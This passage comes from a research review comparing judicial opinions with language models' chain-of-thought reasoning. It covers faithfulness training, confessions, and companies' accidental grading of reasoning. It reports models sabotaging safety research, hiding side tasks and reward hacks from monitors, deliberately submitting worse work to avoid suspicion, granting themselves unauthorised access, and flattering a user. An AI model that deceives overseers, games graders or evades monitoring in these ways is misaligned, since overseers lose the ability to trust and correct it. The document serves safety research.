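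A more direct approach is to reward models for admitting what influenced their answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built a training method around the vary-and-compare test. A model answers a question twice, once with a hint and once without. A second model reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the second model predicts correctly. Hase and Potts then train the first model towards the rewritten reasoning and away from the original.

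On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 87 per cent of influential hints, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The low false-alarm rate suggests that the model had not just learned to add an admission to every answer, the way some judges add a standard statement to every sentence they impose. Monitoring also improved greatly on two sets of ethical questions and on questions about law. Simply telling a model to give faithful reasoning worked much less well.

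The training leads the model to reveal in its reasoning that it is following a hint, but doesn't discourage it from doing so. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that eating it was inconsiderate and would usually count as wrong, writes that it will adjust its answer to match her view, and tells her it wasn't wrong.

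The method barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. A score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms rose from 53 to 57 per cent for these hints, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an answer. Predictions about related questions without hints improved by only about two percentage points. A model trained to admit one kind of influence may therefore still leave out others.

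Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, train models to acknowledge the influence of hints before reinforcement learning begins, so that they already do this when training starts to reward shortcuts. Siegel (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a post for the company Scale AI, reports that this raised transparency from 11 to 94 per cent. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, the same training improved their combined monitoring score by 5 points, against 27 for their own method. The size of that difference is uncertain, because researchers may not get the best results from a method that competes with their own.

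### Confessing in a separate report

A model can also admit misconduct afterwards, when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They tested it on four longer tasks in which its instructions included a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor.

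Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted one when asked, despite instructions not to, and almost never claimed one it didn't have. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. But the model was no less likely to carry out the secret objective or evade the monitor. The details were harder to get, and further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the task.

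Li and colleagues wrote the secret objectives into the instructions, so the model only had to report text it had been given. These tasks leave open the harder question of whether it would report a goal it had picked up in training, perhaps without any written trace.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to build such reports into reinforcement learning. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission cannot lower the score for the main answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those word counts, but the labels were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

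OpenAI tested the idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking with tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, so it doesn't measure how much of the misconduct went unconfessed. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in more than a fifth of those cases.

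In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its violations. According to OpenAI, this happened because a truthful account is usually easier to write than a coherent false one. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they could be useful for detecting cheats that need no written plan, like many in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

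Most failures occurred when the model seemed not to realise it had broken an instruction, a limit that confessions share with judges' opinions. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and says confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Developers who want to prevent violations will be tempted to act on the model's confessions. But if they lower the main answer's score whenever the model confesses to a violation, training will again reward it for not confessing.

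## What happened when AI companies graded reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward so that it stays useful for monitoring. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had failed to do so for several released models. These accidents are the closest thing to field evidence on how grading the chain of thought affects large commercial models.

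### Anthropic's leak

In April 2026, in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it might have made Mythos Preview better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets.

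Reward code can receive a model's reasoning without penalising it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet adds up, for example, may ignore the reasoning. In some cases, though, the reward came from a preference model, which scores text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't open the sales file and will make up the figures, then produces a convincing report. A preference model that reads only the report will probably give it a good score. One that also reads the reasoning may give it a lower score, so the same report would earn more without the admission. The scoring then discourages such admissions, even though nobody designed it to look for misconduct.

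Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. A separate error during the training of Opus 4.6 let graders see the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end. Graders could also see the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

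Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revised the figures and added newer models. The table shows the estimates that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from it in his blog commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | Training episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

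These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8 per cent in the April update, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic later used in training.

Redwood thought the main error should have been easy to catch, for example by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8 per cent of episodes leak, this check misses the problem about once in 4,000 tries, but at the 0.2 per cent that Anthropic now estimates for Opus 4.6, it misses about four times in five. Redwood also suggested changing the chain of thought in many attempts, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the reward changes, which applies the vary-and-compare test to the grader. This would work better for rare leaks because developers can automate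 it.

### What changed in Mythos Preview

In the SHADE-Arena test, a model is told to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model completed the side task undetected in roughly 4 to 5 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. The rate was 0 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and below 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. When the two older models reasoned at greater length, they mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged it. Mythos Preview did better because it reasoned at length about the main task without naming the side task.

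We would expect this kind of change if training had discouraged suspicious reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had concluded by August that the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

The test cannot establish the cause, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with older models rather than with a copy of the same model trained without the leak. The revised estimates show a much larger leak for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, which fits Anthropic's conclusion. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and might have hidden the side task better even without the leak.

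Other tests showed little or no improvement in secrecy. On Minimal-LinuxBench, which also involves a secret side task, Mythos Preview did about as well as Opus. When an investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview kept it less reliably than Opus 4.6. All these tests put the secret in the prompt, and Anthropic notes that a model may be more likely to mention such a secret than a hidden goal it acquired in training.

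A more alarming result in the system card is that Mythos Preview's reasoning often did not match its output when it sabotaged safety research. Outside testers gave an early version of the model records of work in which an AI agent had already taken small steps to compromise such research, and let the model continue. It continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases, and a later version did so in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Among the cases where a model continued the sabotage, the testers found that its reasoning did not match its output in 65 per cent for Mythos Preview, 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

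The 65 per cent figure is better evidence that the model misled people who saw only its output than that the leak taught it to disguise its reasoning. The testers could read the full chain of thought and found outputs that did not match it, so the reasoning must have contained something that the output omitted or contradicted. If a penalty had taught the model to disguise its reasoning, it would have tended to write an innocent chain of thought to go with its innocent output, and the testers would have found fewer discrepancies.

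The testers' set-up was also artificial. They found no sabotage when the models started from scratch, though they warn that the models may have recognised the tests.

Whatever effect the leak had, Mythos Preview could still write very openly in its reasoning about avoiding suspicion. In one test of AI research skills, it found the correct answers and the scoring code, and used them to build unfairly accurate forecasting models. It wrote in its chain of thought that an error near zero would look suspicious, and eventually submitted a less accurate version.

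*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's report of internal signs that, in a small number of training episodes, the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its chain of thought. In one episode, the hidden reasoning was about how to hide certain actions from the grader. The leak may have contributed to the omission, but Yan and Hewitt found in experiments that stated reasoning can leave out a great deal even without any pressure on it.

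Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought gives a complete account of its reasoning. But it expects that if Mythos Preview does not write about a topic, it is not reasoning about that topic through a long series of steps. The company tested whether the chain of thought contained a hidden code by retraining the base model on 9,000 mathematics transcripts, either with the original reasoning or with a paraphrase that would have erased most codes. The two versions performed about equally well, so the original wording probably contained little that a paraphrase would lose. The test covered only mathematics, and a model can leave something out without using a code.

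### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI made a similar disclosure in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought. It scanned past training runs and found that graders, which were language models that read and score attempts, had received the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, published by Redwood, describes the evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

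Redwood's earlier article on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently not putting such pressure on its models' reasoning. Outsiders cannot check this, and OpenAI itself had missed the exposure until it built the scanner.

To test whether the graders' scores depended on the reasoning, OpenAI first compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that both could not see it but had slightly different instructions. So any effect of the reasoning on the scores was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

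OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The score comes from a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, the main measure is

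score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other attempts that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misconduct and clears 80 per cent of innocent attempts scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, whereas its accuracy, the measure that Anwar and colleagues reported, would be high if misconduct were rare.

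OpenAI also trained models with different amounts of pressure on the chain of thought and checked whether various properties of the reasoning changed. The properties did not change, though all but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than were affected in the training of any released model.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also report good results for leading models under ordinary conditions. They had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output), and several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. Because the method measures only how readable and complete the reasoning is by default, the researchers present it as a complement to tests with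 deliberately evasive models. A model could score well on both measures and still omit an embarrassing fact that isn't needed to reach the answer.

### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the exposure would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models. The tests make a large and easily measured loss of monitorability unlikely.

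A narrow loss could have escaped them. Redwood asks readers to imagine that a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and that the grader marks it down only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Since the grader scored 1.5 per cent of all attempts, the penalty would fall on only 15 in every million. (Redwood gives 150, which would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1 per cent of those attempts.)

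The grader comparison is too coarse to detect this. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree 3 per cent of the time. If so, the test could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of scores.

The monitorability score might not change either, because it averages over many kinds of test. Suppose detection depended on mentions of power-seeking in one in 200 cases of misconduct. If the monitor's detection rate for those cases fell from 95 per cent to zero, overall sensitivity would fall by less than half a percentage point. If no test prompted the model to mention power-seeking, the score would not change at all.

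Redwood puts the chance that the exposure led the models to suppress talk of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at perhaps 3 per cent. OpenAI may have evidence against this scenario. Its staff told Redwood they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons, and they or their monitors may have read enough attempts to notice if a model had been mentioning such goals.

Redwood expects that even then, a model that had stopped mentioning a goal would still reveal in its reasoning that it was about to do something harmful, because harmful actions usually take some planning. Monitoring would still help stop the action. But the developers would have lost an early warning that the model had the goal, and they might train later models on its outputs without knowing about the goal.

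How much the evidence convinces readers also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but in several places it still offers reassurance without showing the evidence. Redwood finds the report reasonable if the missing details support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if readers ignore claims without evidence, and not at all convincing if they assume OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure them.

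### Small doses and missing comparisons

When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, the monitor stopped catching the model's cheating. OpenAI's result does not necessarily contradict this, because the two cases differed in how strong the training pressure was and what it penalised.

The laboratory monitor could cancel the whole reward for any attempt, whereas OpenAI's affected grader scored only a small share of attempts, and seeing the reasoning rarely, if ever, changed its scores. The graders' different purposes probably matter more. The laboratory monitor looked for plans to cheat, so leaving such plans out of the reasoning reliably increased the reward. A grader with another job, such as judging whether an answer is helpful, may ignore most of the reasoning. Then leaving something out brings no extra reward, and more exposure to the grader does not make omission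 more common.

A small share of the training can still be a large amount. Redwood supposes that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the affected grader's scores, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been under training pressure. Redwood thinks it plausible that this is more reinforcement learning than in nearly all the published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI keeps the true scale secret for commercial reasons.

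OpenAI's own experiments partly answer this, since most of them applied pressure to more samples than the accident did. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change some properties of reasoning much faster than others, and a rare admission of a bad motive might disappear long before the general tone changes. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions.

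The companies' comparisons were also weaker than those of Baker and colleagues, who had an unpenalised copy of their model. Apart from the repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the companies mainly compared a model with its own earlier versions or with older models. If GPT-5.4 Thinking would have admitted something without the exposure, the actual run doesn't show that the admission is missing. Court records similarly don't show a judge's corrections.

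OpenAI's result is therefore consistent with the laboratory finding and suggests that light, mostly indifferent grading does not cause a broad collapse in monitorability. Anthropic's accident involved a larger share of training, and the company says it probably did some damage. The two cases fit a simple pattern in which more grading does more harm, but two cases from companies with different models, graders and tests cannot establish it.

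### Pressure from other parts of training

Preventing these accidents would not remove all pressure on the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Claude models do not sharply separate private reasoning from their answers and sometimes think in the answer, where graders are meant to look. Training that makes those passages more presentable may do the same to the private reasoning.

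Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and another. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, and those models had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also filtered some of the transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. If a company discards transcripts whose reasoning looks bad, the next model learns from the ones that look acceptable, even though no grader penalises it for a bad thought.

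For this reason, Redwood warns that companies could focus too much on accidental grading. Inherited habits, and pressure on their answers that spread to their reasoning, may each have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of grading did.

Redwood also suggests that pressure mostly changes whether a model mentions something it doesn't need to write down, and is less likely to teach the model to do difficult reasoning invisibly.

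### Company policies

By the end of 2026, both companies were trying to keep the chain of thought out of the reward and had found that a policy was not enough. OpenAI relies on its automatic scanner to catch new cases. Anthropic has introduced controls intended to bring leaks below 0.1 per cent of episodes, according to a news summary on the trading platform Webull. The rate was at least 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

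Anthropic also does not train directly against the monitors it uses to detect misconduct during training, and it tested what might happen if it did. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught, making them harder to detect. After one attempt, every example still triggered a severe warning. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40 per cent of the examples no longer did. The model learned nothing permanent from this exercise, but the results show how much a monitor can fail to catch when the writer gets repeated feedback on what it flags.

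A company gains little from monitors it never acts on, so Anthropic uses their findings indirectly. When a monitor reveals a reward hack, staff find and fix the flaw in the task or the reward, much as Baker and colleagues did. For subtler problems, they build a separate test that recreates the behaviour, then train on other tasks that resemble neither the test nor the original case. They keep the monitors out of this process so that a later drop in warnings is more likely to mean a real improvement. The monitors still influence training, because Anthropic relies partly on their findings to decide what to fix, and problems that no monitor detects remain.

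Early users inside Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself access it should not have had, or destroyed things while trying to finish a task. The company then added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. It did not reward finishing the job on those tasks, because that could have favoured a model that used the same means and hid them. Some tasks began after the misconduct, and rewarded the model for admitting what had gone wrong and not making it worse.

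## Where the comparison between judges and models holds and where it breaks

Judges and models both supply much of the evidence that reviewers have about how they reached a decision. Most other things differ, which limits what evidence about either can tell us about the other. For example, AI companies try to keep their monitors out of the training reward, so that a model gains nothing by writing for them. Courts can't do the same, because an appeals court reads opinions in order to act on them. A trial judge therefore always writes for a reader who can overturn her.

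### Learning what the reviewer wants

Suppose a trial judge closes 400 cases a year. At the rates Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, about 44 would be appealed and six or seven reversed, and each reversal would come with a written explanation of what she got wrong. A model in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a score for each one, with no explanation.

A judge who is reversed six or seven times a year could hardly learn by trial and error which phrases survive an appeal, so she learns from other judges' cases. When the Tenth Circuit wrote that boilerplate remarks would not save a criminal sentence on appeal, every trial judge under it could read the decision and add a paragraph of explanation. Training a model with penalties makes innocent-looking text more likely even if the model has no information about the monitor. The model also can't choose to disregard the reward, whereas a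 federal judge can choose to put up with reversals because only impeachment can remove her from office.

Models, like judges, can learn about a reviewer by reading. The model that Haskins and colleagues trained became harder to catch after reading documents about a monitor, without being penalized. This resembles how judges learn from case law more closely than the usual experiments with penalties do.

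### Who picks the cases, and what the reviewer sees

An appeals court reviews the decisions that losing parties bring to it. The loser knows the case, and his lawyer has good reason to look for faults in the opinion. A monitor has no such helper and depends on what the developers show it. But losers are poorly placed to expose a hidden ground. The bearded man would appeal over his beard if the opinion gave him some sign that it had mattered. And when a jury wrongly acquits, no losing party has a right to appeal. Developers, by contrast, can check every attempt, including those that nobody would complain about.

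An appellate panel sees the opinion and the record, but not the judge's notes, drafts or conversations with her clerks. It can't have her decide the case again with one fact changed. Developers can rerun a model hundreds of times with one fact changed, and can also examine its activations.

The monitor in Baker and colleagues' penalty experiment had much less information than an appeals court has, because it read only the chain of thought. The legal equivalent would be a panel that read opinions without the record, and judges could mislead such a panel far more easily than a real one. The monitor's near-total failure is therefore a poor guide to how often judges succeed in hiding their actual grounds from an appeals court.

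### Knowing that something is hidden

A judge can leave out her actual grounds without being insincere. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defines a sincere speaker as one who means to say something and believes it, and adds that what counts is what she thinks she believes. A judge who thinks she imposed four years because of the victims' losses is sincere, even if the beard changed her decision. All the American judges in the generals' experiment may have been sincere in this sense.

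The same question has a less clear meaning for a model. Sometimes the evidence is in the text, as when Claude Mythos Preview wrote that an error near zero would look suspicious. More often, a penalised model writes innocent reasoning that doesn't show whether the model represents what it left out. The vary-and-compare test works either way, but the remedies differ. A judge who knows what she is hiding may respond to a threat or to her conscience, while one who doesn't know needs a procedure that makes her notice.

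Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, doubts most writers' assumption that a judge who understood her own motives would decide better. He thinks judges should never knowingly deceive, but perhaps should not look too closely at their own motives. A judge whose self-respect depends on believing that she follows the law may avoid results that would make the belief hard to maintain. The belief is partly false, but it restrains her. Altman compares her to two parents who might find the strength to lift a fallen tree because they wrongly think their daughter is under it, and who would lose that strength if somebody told them the truth.

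A judge who accepts Altman's argument can no longer hold the belief it recommends. In *Way Beyond Candor*, Heriot (1991) asks whether the theory leads to its own rejection. Liu's judges showed less bias when they wrote out their reasons before deciding, which is also some evidence against Altman, although writing down legal reasons is not the same as examining one's motives.

### Public justification and private working

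Judges' opinions and models' stated reasons differ most in their purpose. Wald says judges write opinions mainly because unelected judges have to justify telling others what to do, and because people need to see whether different judges apply the same law in the same way. Litigants seem to value the explanation. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was an appeals judge, her court offered an immediate decision to parties who would do without an opinion. Schwartzman quotes her 1985 report, written after nearly five years on the court, that no litigant had yet accepted.

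An opinion can serve both purposes without describing how the judge made up her mind. On an appeals court, it may not give any judge's preferred reasoning, because the author needs at least one colleague to agree. Wald writes that judges often adopt a rationale they like less because it can win a majority. They may also dispose of a disputed issue in a line saying the remaining arguments need no discussion.

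A chain of thought can help a language model reach an answer even if nobody reads it. The model writes piece by piece, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13, and that the three sides add up to 30. If the model can't work out the third side and the total in one go, it can reach 30 only because it has already written down the 13.

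Baker and colleagues describe cheating in similar terms. Once a model has written that a repair seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to make a genuine repair. Writing down the plan therefore helps cause the cheating as well as revealing it.

An appeals court rejects an opinion after the judge has finished deliberating, whereas a penalty on a model's chain of thought changes the deliberation itself. The penalty can therefore be more effective at correcting behavior, because a model that cannot write down a complicated cheat may be unable to carry it out. It can also do more damage, because a model that learns to avoid certain subjects in its reasoning may lose steps it needs for honest work.

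But drafting an opinion can also be part of a judge's reasoning, because it tests the decision. If she finds that the decision "won't write" and has not yet announced the result, she can still change it. Her opinion then partly resembles the triangle calculation.

A chain of thought also doesn't always show the steps a model used to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which researchers deleted a step and the model still gave the same answer. For instance, a model asked for the square root of 144 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12". In other experiments, models solved problems they had previously failed when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation that the additional text allows, regardless of its meaning.

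A model can even write a chain of thought by working backwards from an answer. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. When the researchers traced the internal computation, they found that the model had started from the 4 and produced the 0.8 to fit. Frank thought judges do something very similar.

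Barez and colleagues suggest that reasoning text may be more faithful on hard tasks, where the model depends on it. If so, a chain of thought most resembles a judicial opinion when the model could have answered without it.

### Which text is the counterpart of an opinion?

After finishing a task, a model usually explains its answer to the user. This explanation resembles a judicial opinion in purpose more than the chain of thought does, because it comes after the decision and addresses the person the decision affects. Companies also train models to give answers that people like.

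Such explanations can fail in the same way as judicial opinions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method was valid, but the model's explanation left out the lookup.

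The chain of thought is more like a judge's private notes than the judge's opinion. But in review it plays the role of the opinion, because it is the text that the monitor reads and can reject.

The penalty experiments resemble a system in which the appeals court reads a judge's private notes and reverses her for what it finds there. Judges would soon leave out of their notes anything that might get them reversed, and some would stop working out their reasoning in writing. Ordinary appellate review does not have this effect, because the appeals court never sees the notes.

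Research on judges' opinions is probably a better guide to what models tell users than to their reasoning, because opinions and answers to users are both written under strong pressure to be acceptable. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's reasoning often did not match its output. They were in effect comparing a judge's private notes with the published opinion, which no appeals court can do.

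Having two texts also gives developers a choice that courts lack. Baker and colleagues note that a company that shows users the raw chain of thought has to make it comply with the company's content rules, which puts pressure on the reasoning. They suggest having another model write a summary for users, so that the company can polish the summary and leave the reasoning alone for monitoring.

### Discovery and justification

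Whether a gap between stated reasons and actual grounds matters depends on what stated reasons are for. Legal philosophers distinguish discovery, which is how a judge reaches a decision, from justification, which is how she defends it in public. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom with making the distinction prominent in legal theory. Wasserstrom used it to settle the dispute between legal realists and formalists, who were not really contradicting each other because the realists had been studying discovery and the formalists justification. He thought legal theory should focus on justification. A justification can be sound however the decision was reached, just as a proof can be valid even if the mathematician first guessed the theorem in a dream.

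The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a related view about rules in general. According to Silveira, Raz thought that what matters is whether people do what a rule requires, even by chance, not whether the rule guided them. By this standard, a reward-seeking model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice has done nothing wrong, though its developers would still want to know its motive.

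Bruce Anderson objected that discovery and justification are not so separate, because testing a possible decision takes the same kind of insight as thinking of one, and a judge goes back and forth between the two until she decides. Silveira builds on this by distinguishing the reasons, acts and processes involved in discovery from those involved in justification. For example, writing an opinion is a different act from reaching a decision, but the same reasons may appear in both. Anderson's account also fits a chain of thought, in which a model may propose, check and revise in a single text.

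Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, draws the practical conclusion from Wasserstrom's position. He writes that it would be unfortunate if a judge did not believe her stated reasons, but that whether the decision is justifiable depends on how well she has reasoned. This view has much in its favor. A defendant who got the right sentence for reasons that stand up to criticism has little to complain about. A panel can also check an argument without knowing anything about the person who made it, just as a programmer can check a program without knowing who wrote it.

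The view is much weaker when good reasons support more than one result. Suppose the fraud file could justify either two years or four. A judge could then write a sound opinion for either sentence. In the invented experiment, every opinion may justify its own sentence, but a man who got four years instead of two because of his beard would not learn this from the opinion. Judges can therefore treat people unequally even when all their opinions are sound.

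Schwartzman's own reply to Golding is about correction. He accepts that a judge can give a sufficient reason without believing in it, but thinks she is more likely to give a good reason if she does. When she is insincere, her critics also address the wrong reason. They may refute what she wrote about the seriousness of the offence, but if the beard was her actual ground, she can find another argument and keep the sentence.

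A judge's reason also applies beyond the case at hand. If she sentences a man to four years because he abused his clients' trust, she implies that others who do the same deserve a similar sentence. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that people who give a reason commit themselves, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases of the same kind in the same way. Sherwin, another legal scholar, observes that modern judges openly admit to creating law for future cases when they explain their decisions.

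A disguised opinion abuses this commitment. Either later judges follow a rule that its author adopted only as cover, or she ignores the rule herself when the next defendant is clean-shaven. A model's chain of thought carries no such commitment, because its reasoning in one task is not a precedent for the next. Any consistency between tasks has to come from training.

### How candid a judge has to be

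The classic defence of candour is David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). According to Fallon's *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Shapiro held that a judge must not write what she does not believe, or omit something when she knows the omission will mislead. Fallon adds that people's general interest in not being lied to is especially strong when the speaker can use the power of the state against them. Shapiro expressly left self-deception out of his discussion, so a judge who omits the beard's influence from her opinion breaks his rule only if she has noticed that influence.

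Few writers openly favour lying, but several would allow judges to be less than frank. Schwartzman lists their reasons, including getting the public to obey controversial rulings, preserving the courts' legitimacy and avoiding a flood of separate opinions. Posner regrets how little candour there is. He thinks judges want losing parties to be less hostile and the other branches of government not to see them as rivals, so they say they merely apply the law.

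Fallon's best example is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court set the test for laws that treat men and women differently. Justice Brennan wanted the strictest test but could not get five votes for it. His opinion adopted a middle test without describing it as a compromise, and that test has lasted. Fallon thinks making judges explain such bargains might do more harm than good.

He therefore distinguishes a judge's duties from the ideal she should aim for. She must believe her arguments, must not mislead on purpose, and must try to make her reasoning intelligible. Ideally, she also discloses the moral or political views that influenced her, but failing to do so normally breaches no duty, even if those views decided the case. Hageman's *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* discusses the claim that Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold a health insurance law out of concern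 for the Supreme Court's reputation. According to its subtitle, reasons from outside the law require a legal justification "and no more".

These arguments are persuasive for compromises between judges who disagree about the law, but they do not excuse leaving out the beard. The judge does that because no court would accept it as a reason, whereas Brennan left out a preference that he could have defended in public, and had defended in an earlier case. The arguments also have little force for a chain of thought that only a monitor reads, since no colleague's vote or public confidence in a court depends on it.

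### Predicting behaviour or explaining it

Baker and colleagues take a position on models that sounds like Golding's. They argue that only a model's outputs affect the world, so a bad thought should not matter unless it eventually changes an output. They also consider full faithfulness impractical, since probably only the complete set of activations could represent the whole reasoning process. Checking whether a program cheats is much easier.

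They therefore define faithfulness relative to one property at a time. A chain of thought is faithful with respect to a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. It can meet this definition even if the rest of the model's reasoning stays hidden.

The resemblance to Golding is limited. He asks whether a judge's stated reasons are good, while people monitoring a model ask whether its text reveals what it will do. If a model writes that it plans to skip the tests, that text is very useful to a monitor as a warning, even though it is a terrible justification.

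Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought used as an explanation should identify every factor that made an important causal difference and correctly describe how the factors combined, though it need not list every internal computation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it labeled 217 as relying on the chain of thought being faithful in their methods or safety arguments. The true number may be a good deal lower, because in a check of 100 papers, GPT-4o had put ten in this group that a human reader did not.

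Barez and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not too strict a standard for models, even though people rationalise too. They give three reasons. First, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Second, developers can train a model to hide its aims, even by accident, whereas people do not normally undergo training that separates what they say from what they think. Third, developers may inspect a model's activations, while nobody may inspect a person's thoughts at will.

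The comparison is between models and people in general, and it fits judges less well. A panel can check an opinion against the record, but the losing party cannot question the judge about what led to her decision. Legal training also teaches judges which reasons belong in an opinion, and China's ban on citing precedent goes further by forbidding a legitimate reason. The third reason for demanding more of models also applies to the comparison with judges and seems the strongest, because developers can check models in ways that would be intolerable if used on a judge.

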